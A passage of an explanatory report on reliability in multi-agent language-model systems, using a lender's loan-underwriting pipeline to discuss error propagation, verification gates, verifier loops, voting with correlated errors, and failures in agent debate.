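Bu and colleagues then added an inspector agent. Accuracy rose by 36 to 61 percentage points more when the inspector could see the problem than when it could not. On two of the models, the inspector without access to the problem changed no answers. The reviewer in the snowball pipeline was in a similar position to the inspector without access.

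These models were small, and a word problem fits in a paragraph. A loan file may run to hundreds of pages, so a later agent would need to be shown the right page.

### Predicting how far an error will travel

The experiments so far measure what happened in particular pipelines. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model for predicting how errors spread between agents, based on how each agent behaves individually. The model is called REPA, for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents.

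The researchers run a system twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error planted in the input. Another language model then compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for four types of error: factual mistakes, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.

From many such pairs, REPA estimates two tables of numbers for each agent. Table A describes how changes in the source and in other agents' messages alter what the agent receives. Table M describes how a change in what it receives alters what it produces. For agent v,

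change in input = Aᵥ × (changes in the source and in incoming messages)
change in output = Mᵥ × (change in input)

REPA then combines the tables by multiplying along each path between agents and adding the results. Suppose that, for a single type of error, the analyst passes on 0.9 of a change and the recommender passes on 0.5. A change of 0.4 in the extracted data becomes 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18 in the recommendation. If the recommender also reads the extractor's record directly, and that path contributes 0.12, the predicted change is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30.

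For the whole system, the calculation is

ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)MBz

z is the change at the source, and B places it in the workflow. M applies each agent's own response, and each W carries the change across one more link and through the next agent. The identity matrix I accounts for changes that cross no link. L is the number of links in the longest path, and C selects the final output.

Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on six arrangements of agents and three Qwen models, using questions that require facts from several documents. They compared the predicted order of the test conditions, from least to most affected, with the measured order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order, averaged 0.84. A simpler method that related the source to the final output, ignoring the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

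REPA is much less useful for predicting the size of an effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. REPA predicts how much the output will change, not how likely it is to be wrong. The scoring model had information about the planted error and an instruction to ignore it, which may have affected the scores.

The ranking can still show where help would do the most good. Yu and colleagues used REPA to choose one agent in each system and gave it retrieved documents relevant to the question. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than without retrieval, and the systems used 16% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for). Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens. With the two newer models, accuracy was about the same either way, but with the oldest it was lower when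 only one agent received the documents.

A source shared by several agents deserves particular care. In the same study, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points when all the agents that read a common input received the same factual error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

### Where to put the checks

For the lender, the most useful place for a gate is between the extractor and the analyst. The cash flow there is still a printed number with a page reference, and every later result depends on it. Such a gate can also take little time and computation. Singh and Pawar's three gates made no model calls and added about 0.9 seconds in total.

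The gate should check what the figure means as well as its digits. The handoff record gives the period as 2025, so code can compare that with the source column's heading. This test would have caught the misreading, which the bank statements would have seemed to support.

A second gate should work differently from the first, since repeating the same check caught only five more errors in the snowball experiment. Before the recommender's proposal goes further, a verifier could reread the cash flow on page 7 and recalculate the ratio. It should not see the extractor's answer until it has finished. Because the verifier reopens the document, it needs the same safeguards against hidden instructions as the extractor.

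Finding an error does little good if the system keeps relying on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, there was evidence of the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. The agents or their software responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the mistaken information. People have not yet checked these annotations, but the pattern fits the ignored corrections in the snowball experiment.

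When a gate corrects the cash flow, the software should therefore discard the ratio, the assessment and the proposal, and produce them again. If the gate cannot establish the right figure, it should refer the file to the credit officer.

The lender should check most carefully where a small error would change the outcome. At $190,000, the applicant passes by only $2,500, so a 1.3% overstatement would reverse the result. Code can calculate this margin for every file and require a second reading when it is small. The 2% tolerance in Singh and Pawar's gates would be too loose for such cases, because it would accept a true cash flow of $186,000 recorded as $188,000. That error raises the ratio from 1.24 to 1.25 and puts the applicant above the threshold.

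A check at the end is still worthwhile because the later agents can introduce their own errors. It needs access to the source documents and the ability to send the file back, and it should run before the credit officer sees the proposal.

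## How a single agent generates a decision and another checks it

Once the applicant's figures pass their checks, the recommender turns them into a proposal. A language model can do this in a single step if someone gives it the file and asks what the lender should do. Splitting the work into several steps makes it easier to test and lets the lender assign each step to a model, ordinary code or a person.

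### From evidence to a proposal

The lender first limits the options to approve, decline or refer. Policy may shorten this list. This applicant's ratio of 1.20 is below the required 1.25, so code can remove "approve" before the options reach the recommender. The lender also lists and defines the criteria, such as the coverage ratio and any missed payments.

The recommender then needs an estimate of how likely the applicant is to default, and a decision rule that combines this estimate with what the lender stands to gain or lose. The software records the options, evidence, estimate and rule along with the result. If a vital fact is missing, the agent abstains by referring the file.

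To convert a coverage ratio of 1.20 into a probability of default, the lender needs records of how often similar borrowers defaulted. A language model will readily supply a percentage, but the lender needs to calibrate it against known outcomes, as with a specialist model's confidence score.

### When to approve and when to refer

Suppose a loan earns the lender $6,000 if the borrower repays it and loses $44,000 if not. If p is the chance of default, approval is worth on average

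6,000(1 − p) − 44,000p = 6,000 − 50,000p

Declining earns nothing, so approval is worthwhile only when the probability of default, p, is below 6,000/50,000, or 12%. A loan with an 85% chance of repayment loses money on average because the possible loss is more than seven times the possible gain.

Cases could also go to a credit officer whose review costs $300 and who, in this example, always knows which loans will default. Referral is worth 6,000(1 − p) − 300, since the officer approves only the good loans. This beats outright approval when 44,000p is more than 300, or once p passes about 0.7%. It beats declining until p reaches 95%, so the rule sends almost every case to a person.

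Real officers make mistakes. If the officer approves 90% of the loans that borrowers would repay and 30% of those that would default, referral is worth 5,100 − 18,600p and is the best option only when p is between about 2.9% and 27%.

| Chance of default | Approve outright | Refer to a perfect officer | Refer to a fallible officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5,750 | $5,670 | $5,007 |
| 5% | $3,500 | $5,400 | $4,170 |
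| 12% | $0 | $4,980 | $2,868 |
| 30% | −$9,000 | $3,900 | −$480 |

Officers' time is also limited. The lender can account for this by raising the notional cost of a review until the number of referrals fits the hours available. At $1,500 per review, the range for referral narrows to applicants with a 6.7% to 21% chance of default. These are the files closest to 12%, where approving and declining are worth the same and a second opinion helps most. The lender would now approve an applicant with a 5% chance of default without review, unless policy ruled that out.

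*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* therefore treats the boundary between accepting, rejecting and referring as a policy choice that depends on the relative costs of errors, reviews and delay. The sums above count only the lender's money. They value a refusal at zero, which leaves out the loss to a sound business that cannot get a loan.

### Letting the model apply the rule

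The lender could put these amounts in the recommender's instructions and let the model decide. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models respond to such stakes. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is at least

λ / (1 + λ)

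The loan has the same structure. Its λ is 44,000/6,000, or about 7.3, so the lender should approve only when it is at least 88% sure of repayment.

The researchers raised λ from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 9% to 99%. The models hardly changed how often they abstained, even when told to use their confidence in deciding. The researchers then applied the formula themselves to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many subjects, this improved all ten models' scores when penalties were high. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

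All ten still scored below the zero they would have earned by never answering. Most were far too confident. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89% but was wrong much more often than that implies. Fixed code can apply a threshold correctly but can't correct the confidence estimates it is given.

Newer models do much better on that exam and may also handle penalties better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B did take its confidence into account, abstaining more when it was less confident. But it gave its confidence too little weight, since a one-point rise in confidence offset only a 0.66-point rise in the threshold it had to meet.

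### Dividing judgement from calculation

A language model can also structure the problem while ordinary code does the weighting and ranking. *Agentic AI Architecture for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Ferreira, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design and illustrates it with a transport authority choosing among four sites for a mobility hub. "Generative agents", which use a language model, turn people's descriptions into an objective, a list of options and a set of criteria, and suggest how much more one criterion matters than another. "Logical agents", which are ordinary code, calculate the weights, scores and ranking. People review the work at six of the twelve stages, with a limit of two or three rounds of revision, and no agent can override what they have confirmed.

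The weights come from the analytic hierarchy process, a method that compares criteria two at a time. Suppose an agent suggests that environmental impact matters three times as much as cost, cost twice as much as access, and environmental impact six times as much as access. The weights are then 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Code multiplies each site's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the results.

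Code can also detect contradictions. If the agent had made the same first two comparisons but rated access twice as important as environmental impact, the consistency ratio would be about 0.63. The usual limit is 0.10, so the comparisons would go back for revision.

With this division, the same confirmed inputs always produce the same ranking. The ranking can still be poor, because the weights began as a model's suggestions and a person may have approved them without much thought. Ferreira and colleagues have not built the system, and their design treats estimated scores as certain once someone has confirmed them.

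The underwriting study offers some evidence that dividing a decision among agents helps. With GPT-5.2, the three-agent design was right on 86.5% of applications, compared with 77.6% for a single call. The single call did slightly better on applications that openly broke one rule (84.3% against 81.9%), so the extra steps were useful mainly on harder applications. A language model made the final decision in both designs, so the study does not show what would happen if code made it. As a safeguard, code referred an application to a person whenever it could not parse the model's output.

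### An auditable clinical agent

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built Decision2Care, an agent that investigates emergency patients and makes decisions without writing any text. A decision model reads the patient's record and answers questions by giving either a probability for each of several named options, such as the possible diagnoses, or the probability that a statement is true, for example that the patient needs a particular blood test now.

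A separate controller applies fixed rules to the answers. It carries out the most probable action on the menu, and orders a test when its probability reaches 0.5. The result is added to the record, and the process repeats until the model chooses to give a final diagnosis. The model can only score actions on the menu, so it cannot order a test that does not exist.

The software saves every question, the record at that moment, the probabilities and the rule, so a reviewer can repeat any step or remove a result and see what changes. For one patient with abdominal pain after gallbladder surgery, the probability of a blood clot in the lung was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A written explanation is weaker evidence because a model may leave out the findings that led to its decision.

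Bao and colleagues ran the system on the records of 546 past admissions covering 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, an agent whose language model writes out its reasoning and its requests for tests.

| | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2 with three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 86.5% | 86.1%, 89.9% and 91.7% |
| Median time per case | 2.2 seconds | 92 to 100 seconds |
| Cost of all 546 cases | $1.31 | $20.50 to $79.70 |

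Decision2Care was much faster and cheaper but less accurate than MIRA-v2 with either of its two better models. Two other decision models scored 85.9% and 87.2% with the same controller and questions, so the result does not depend on one model.

The system's confidence scores also helped identify which cases to pass to a clinician. The researchers kept the 269 diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.70, about half of the total, and 265 of them were correct. The rest, which were flagged for a clinician, included 67 of the 71 wrong diagnoses.

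In the saved record, each of the four confident errors traces back to a single imaging report. In one case, the report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent adopted that as the diagnosis, but the hospital had recorded pancreatitis. Removing the report corrected three of the four errors.

No patient's care depended on these decisions, and the researchers call for trials on new patients. They tested confidence only as a way to rank cases and did not establish that it was calibrated, which a lender would need for its 12% rule. The 0.5 threshold for ordering a test also treats a needless test and a missed one as equally bad. A lender could not use the same threshold, because it would lose a lot of money by approving every loan with a better than even chance of repayment.

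### The generator-verifier loop

A second agent can check the proposal before it goes further. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a generator produces an output and a verifier compares it with stated criteria. The verifier accepts the output or returns it with feedback for the generator to use in a revision. The loop ends when the verifier accepts an output or the agents reach a limit on rounds. At the limit, the software uses a fallback, such as passing the case to a person or returning the best attempt with a warning.

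The limit prevents an endless exchange when the generator cannot fix the problem. It also gives bad proposals fewer chances to pass. If a verifier rejects 61% of bad proposals and the generator submits three bad ones in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 77%, assuming the checks are independent. For the lender, one revision followed by referral to the credit officer would be a sensible limit.

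Anthropic warns that a verifier whose only instruction is to check whether the output is good will approve it without real scrutiny. "Good" names nothing to look up or calculate, and a fluent proposal looks good whether or not its figures are right. The lender's verifier needs questions that a specific observation could answer with "no":

| Question | What the verifier needs to see |
|---|---|
| Is the proposal one of the permitted options? | The list of options |
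| Does the ratio equal cash flow divided by debt payments? | The handoff record |
| Does the proposal follow from the ratio under the lender's policy? | The record and the policy |
| Is the cash flow the figure for 2025 on page 7? | The accounts |

A proposal based on the misread cash flow of $190,000 would pass the first three questions, since approval follows correctly from that figure. Without access to the accounts, a verifier can test only whether the proposal is consistent with the record. Code can answer those three questions with less computation than a model, so a verifier that can read is best used on the last question.

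Checking for consistency still has some value. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a verifier on simulated customer-service tasks such as refunds and exchanges. The verifier used the same model as the agent it checked, saw at most the last eight messages and could not access the database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%), but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Because the check came after the agent had acted, the agent might already have issued a refund that the verifier rejected. The lender's verifier avoids this problem because it runs before anyone issues an approval.

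Zhang and colleagues value a verifier by multiplying the loss from a wrong acceptance by the reduction in wrong acceptances, then subtracting the running cost. Their verifier cost less than one cent per case to run in their test, so even a small loss would justify using it. But their formula counts a correct result as a success even when the verifier withholds it, so it omits the cost of false alarms. For the lender, a false alarm costs $300 if the file goes to the credit officer and up to $6,000 if the applicant borrows elsewhere.

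### How well models check each other

Models are usually better at checking another model's work than their own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model is right 70% of the time and 80% of the answers its verifier accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points. The gain was largest when the verifier came from a different family of models and smallest when a model checked itself. Verification helped most with mathematical and logical problems. *PROVE* (2026) found the same advantage for questions about medical images, where checks by another model had an AUROC of 0.821 and self-checks 0.726.

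*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-checking can fail badly. Six small models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers about medical images, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had produced it. In five-round loops, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the question set, were still wrong at the end and had been accepted.

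Even when a model worked out the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. The lender should therefore use a different model or method to read page 7 a second time.

A narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model find a visible detail on which the proposed answer and a rival answer disagreed. A fresh copy of the model reported that detail without seeing either answer, and the system kept the proposed answer only if the detail supported it. This reduced wrong acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. The lender's check of the year at the top of the column uses this kind of question.

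Adding more verifiers may help less than expected, since models tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a finding that the verdicts of nine leading models used as judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

Verifiers can also be too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an agent has completed a task. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The programs written by GPT-6 Astra, which did best overall, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones. In the records the researchers analysed in detail, most wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task.

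GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker for a task involving a customer's credit card. Its list of allowed tools left out a harmless query that the task permitted, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own test case left out the same query, and the model submitted the checker without confirming that any valid solution could pass.

A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that a verifier works. The lender should test its verifier on old files with known answers, including sound applications with unusual paperwork, and count how many it wrongly sends back.

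## How several agents reach a joint decision

The lender could ask several recommenders to decide on the same file and combine their answers, instead of relying on one recommender and a verifier. Code can count their votes, another agent can merge their analyses, or the recommenders can debate the case. Each method costs more than a single recommender, and the extra spending helps little if the agents all make the same mistakes.

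### Voting

To hold a vote, the coordinator sends the file to five recommenders without showing any of them the others' answers. Each returns one of the permitted options, and code selects the most common one. The designers decide in advance how to handle ties. The lender, for example, could refer tied files to the credit officer.

Suppose there is one right answer and one wrong one, each recommender is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

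10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

The vote helps only because each agent is right more often than wrong. This is a condition of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on when majorities can be trusted. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) notes that when each agent is less than 50% likely to answer a question correctly, adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. Five agents each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

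Now suppose that in half the cases all five recommenders share one judgement. Their five votes are then a single vote repeated five times, which is right 80% of the time. Over all cases, the majority is right

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.87

of the time. The loss of seven points looks modest, but sharing does much more damage to the value of a unanimous vote.

| | Independent errors | One shared judgement in half the cases |
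|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 94% | 87% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 10% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 99.9% | 85% |

Shared errors also make stricter voting rules less effective. A bad loan costs far more than a missed good one, so a lender might require four votes for approval instead of three. If the agents' errors were independent, this would cut the share of bad loans approved from 5.8% to 0.7%. If the agents shared a judgement in half the cases, that share would fall only from 12.9% to 10.3%, while the share of good loans not approved would rise from 13% to 23%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) therefore chooses the threshold from measured patterns of shared error, using votes by 28 models on four tasks.

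### Why copies of a model fail together

Five copies of one model have the same training and therefore the same gaps in their knowledge. Their answers differ only because each copy chooses its words partly at random. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of lease, all five copies will tend to misread it. In the extreme case, where the model is always right on 80% of files and always wrong on the rest, the majority is also right on 80% of files, however many copies vote.

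In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) drew 74,944 answers from models with their reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the mode was on. Weighting votes by confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and question set, after correction for the number of tests.

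Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

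A short formula converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes. If n agents vote and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), then

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In the example with shared judgement in half the cases, ρ is 0.5, so the five recommenders are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 judges made from several models and prompts. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new model family adds more than a new prompt. The whole panel did better than any single judge, but it was equivalent to only about 2.6 votes. At its average correlation of 0.36, adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.8.

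Unanimous errors are also much more common than they would be if judges erred independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

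### Merging analyses

A merging model reads each agent's reasons, so it can side with a minority that has the better argument. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes such a system for multiple-choice questions. A dispatcher model breaks the question into three sub-questions, for example about the concept involved, the options that can be eliminated and the consistency of the answer. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-chat and Grok-2 each receive the full question and one sub-question. They work in parallel, and each writes an analysis of about 500 words that ends with a provisional answer. The merging model then compares the three analyses and gives one final answer, which may be an option that none of the three chose.

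Zhou and Chan compared this with a majority vote of the same three models on 300 questions from each of three collections: MMLU (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options per question) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| | ORCH | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.3% | 74.0% | 76.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3% | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 39.7% | 44.0% |

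ORCH cost about three times as much as the vote and took 11 to 18 seconds per question instead of three. Its lead over the best single model on MMLU was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09), but the other two leads were.

The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from merging. The voting models returned only an answer, while ORCH's agents wrote out their reasoning first, which alone helps a great deal with arithmetic. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) report in *Debate or Vote* that one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 87% on GSM8K problems working alone. A fairer test would compare merging with a vote among the final answers from ORCH's three analyses. When Zhou and Chan removed one agent, Grok-2, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell only from 73.3% to 70.0%.

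For the lender, merging recommendations makes most sense when the agents examine different matters, such as repayment history, the purpose of the loan and the state of the trade, because their answers are then not votes on one question. The merging step is the weak point, since a single misreading there decides the outcome.

### Debate

A debate starts like a vote, with independent answers. In the next round, each agent sees the others' answers and reasons, then keeps or changes its own. The rounds continue until the agents agree or reach a limit. If they still disagree at the limit, a vote or a moderator settles the result. In the loan case, one recommender might propose approval and another might point out that the bank statements don't match the accounts.

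Choi and colleagues tested whether debate improves on voting alone. They ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions and compared a vote on the first answers with the result after debate.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

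They also give a mathematical reason for expecting no gain. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of balls. Suppose an agent holds three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It hears from a peer with the same belief and adds a ball for whatever the peer answers. There is a 60% chance that its belief rises to 4/6 and a 40% chance that it falls to 3/6. The average is

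0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

The belief can move either way, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. The proof assumes that agents count their peers' answers without judging the reasons behind them. Supporters of debate would reject that assumption, because they expect debate to help through the exchange of reasons.

### How debates fail

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, Virginia Tech, October 2026) examines what happens while agents debate. Teams of three to seven agents worked on 7,300 tasks in finance, medicine, ethics, coding and other subjects, usually for at most five rounds. The researchers then analysed the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

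The researchers defined six broad categories of failure in advance: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. GPT-5.4-nano condensed each failed debate into an evidence card and suggested three to eight tags for what went wrong. The researchers merged near-duplicate tags and had the model sort the tags into the categories. They grouped the remaining tags by similarity, and another model reviewed whether each group needed a new label. A debate could have several labels.

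To validate the result, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, at first in their own words without seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 98.1% fitted one of the broad categories and 93.4% fitted a specific label. The automatic labels matched the final human ones well, with an F1 of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for specific labels.

The researchers then had a model look for errors in 500 debates that had ended with the right answer, without showing it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

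| Share of debates with the error | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus (one type of consensus error) | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persists after a correction (one type of recovery error) | 8% | 60% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful teams also make mistakes but recover from them. This is partly true by definition, because a team that makes mistakes and still ends with the right answer has usually recovered from them. The labelling also differed, because the model was told which debates had failed. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, which is more informative because it suggests that better first answers alone would not prevent many of these failures.

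Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Reasoning errors became less common and consensus errors more common, and in later rounds agents mostly failed to correct earlier errors. The agents' stated confidence did not indicate whether a debate would succeed, as it rose by 10.5 points in failed debates and by 5.5 points in successful ones.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) shows that agents can converge in this way without hearing each other's arguments. In its experiments, judges were unanimous on only 25% of items before debate, and one round of debate made unanimity far more common. Showing judges their peers' verdicts without the reasons reproduced 91.5% of the increase, and asking each judge to reconsider alone reproduced 79.6%.

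Agents that reach agreement usually settle on the initial majority's answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups that began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous ended on the original majority answer 73% to 83% of the time. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found signs inside models that an agent that yields to the others may still represent the premise behind its earlier answer. This does not prove that the agent still believes it, but it is another reason not to count the agents' final answers as independent opinions.

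### Evidence, team size and roles

Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of a team at a time and ran both versions on the same questions. Giving the team access to evidence through retrieval made the largest difference. It cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a correct minority, which happened in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven. Assigning explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made teams switch back and forth between answers less often but did not reduce overall failures.

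The agents all ran on open models, most of them small, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The strongest models of late 2026 might recover more often. The tasks were question-and-answer exercises, without the files and long records of a real lending system.

### An early-warning monitor

The same researchers built a monitor that predicts, after each round, whether a particular error will begin in the next one. It uses the agents' stated confidence and the pattern of their answers, such as how they split and which ones have changed sides, but it does not read their messages. The researchers tested it on 304 debates, half of which had ended correctly.

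| Error predicted | Affected debates caught in time | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 69% | 60% |
| Failure to resolve a disagreement | 70% | 52% |
| Failure to recover after an agent gives no answer | 74% | 88% |

The monitor misses between a quarter and a third of the errors, although the paper's introduction describes the share it catches as "very high". A rule that warns whenever the agents disagree catches about 97% of the cases of premature consensus, but fewer than half of its warnings are right. A rule that warns whenever an agent gives no answer catches 92% of the cases of the last error in the table, and 74% of its warnings are right. Code can apply either rule without any training. Pitre and colleagues did not test whether acting on a warning improves the final answer.

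### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Agents in a debate may know different things. Suppose every recommender sees healthy accounts, but only one knows about an unpaid tax bill and only one other knows that the applicant's largest customer is leaving. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, meaning that the shared facts favour the wrong choice and the right one becomes clear only when the group pools what each member knows.

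Anthropic tested groups of four agents on such problems, with 400 episodes per model. The agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent holding all the facts scored close to 100%.

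A coin toss between two options would be right half the time, so most of the groups did worse than chance. The shared facts misled them, and the discussion did not correct the error. Anthropic compares this with human groups, whose members often fail to mention a fact that only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree. If a loan file fits into one model's context, the lender should give all of it to one agent before considering a debate.

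### When debate helps

Some evidence favours debate. In the Virginia Tech experiments, the final answer corrected a wrong initial majority in 20.7% of debates and overturned a correct one in only 3.6%. Medical questions may inflate the average, since an agent gave no answer at some point in about half of those debates. But debate also improved results on four of the other five question sets, and worsened them only on ethical judgements. Many of these teams mixed different models, whereas Choi and colleagues mainly used copies of one model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise found that discussion improved accuracy only in panels of different models and reduced it in panels of identical ones.

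Agents built on different models may still rarely change their choices during a debate if they all have the same information. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents with the same context changed their choice in only 4% to 5% of turns, even when they came from different model families. The paper recommends giving agents different information or tools, but does not test this.

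*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) did test it on 375 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. Three agents all received the most relevant half of the documents, and the software divided the rest among them. Each agent made a forecast and explained it, read the others' forecasts and explanations, then forecast again.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent that reasons step by step | 69.9% |
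| Divided documents, no discussion | 74.1% |
| Divided documents, discussion with reasons | 77.9% |
| Divided documents, discussion with forecasts only | 70.4% |
| Divided documents, an extra round of discussion | 75.7% |
| All documents to every agent, discussion with reasons | 75.7% |

Sharing reasons made the largest difference, at 7.5 points. Li and colleagues call dividing the evidence among agents the key to their result, but it added only 2.2 points, or about eight questions out of 375, over giving every agent all the documents. Their agents also had an easier task than Anthropic's, because nobody had arranged the shared documents to point to the wrong answer.

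Whether debate helps also depends on the type of decision. *SLMJury* (2026) found that debate made small models worse at yes-or-no verdicts, and no debating group did better than its strongest member. The paper attributes this to agents having little to discuss when they give only a verdict, so a confident wrong answer can displace a correct one. A debate over "approve or decline" carries the same risk unless the recommending agents have to discuss particular figures and documents.

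### Protecting useful disagreement

One safeguard is to make every agent commit to an answer before it sees the other agents' answers. Most debates already begin this way, but the safeguard only helps if the software keeps and uses those first answers. Choi and colleagues tested the strictest version, which decides by the first answers alone, and it beat debate on average. Disagreement among the first answers also helps identify hard cases. In the Virginia Tech study, teams that agreed at once were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for teams that needed more rounds. The lender could therefore send any file with a split first vote to the credit officer instead of starting a debate.

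Another approach is to protect dissent during the discussion. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tested a method that regulates which agents debate each other as the group's views change. In ordinary debate, agents in a correct minority gave way to a wrong majority in 23% to 51% of cases, depending on the question set. The method reduced this to between 13% and 18%. Agents in a wrong minority, by contrast, became more willing to accept a correct majority. Accuracy rose on all four question sets, but the test used only one small model, Qwen3-8B.

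Choi and colleagues tried nearly the opposite, telling agents to keep an answer that matched the majority or sometimes to adopt the majority's answer. This improved debate, but the average never exceeded the 76.9% from a plain vote. Favoring the majority also gives a correct minority less chance of being heard.

Designers can also require agents to give evidence before changing their answers. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), agents could adopt an answer only if they gave a reason for it. Ordinary debate left 14% to 15% of questions without a majority answer, and the rule reduced this to 0.4%. These figures measure how stable the agreement is, not whether it is correct. Pitre and colleagues recommend also having a supervisor check the evidence for competing answers before the group finishes, but they have not tested this.

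Agreement is also a poor signal for ending a debate. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), answers that all the agents agreed on before the final round were right 68% to 95% of the time, depending on the subject. As an alternative, the paper tests a statistical rule that uses past cases to determine which answers remain plausible and allows the system to act only when one is left.

Whichever method the lender chooses, the credit officer should see each recommender's first answer and reasons along with the final count. A 5–0 vote for approval may have begun as 3–2, and one of the two agents that switched may have been the only one to detect the unpaid tax bill.

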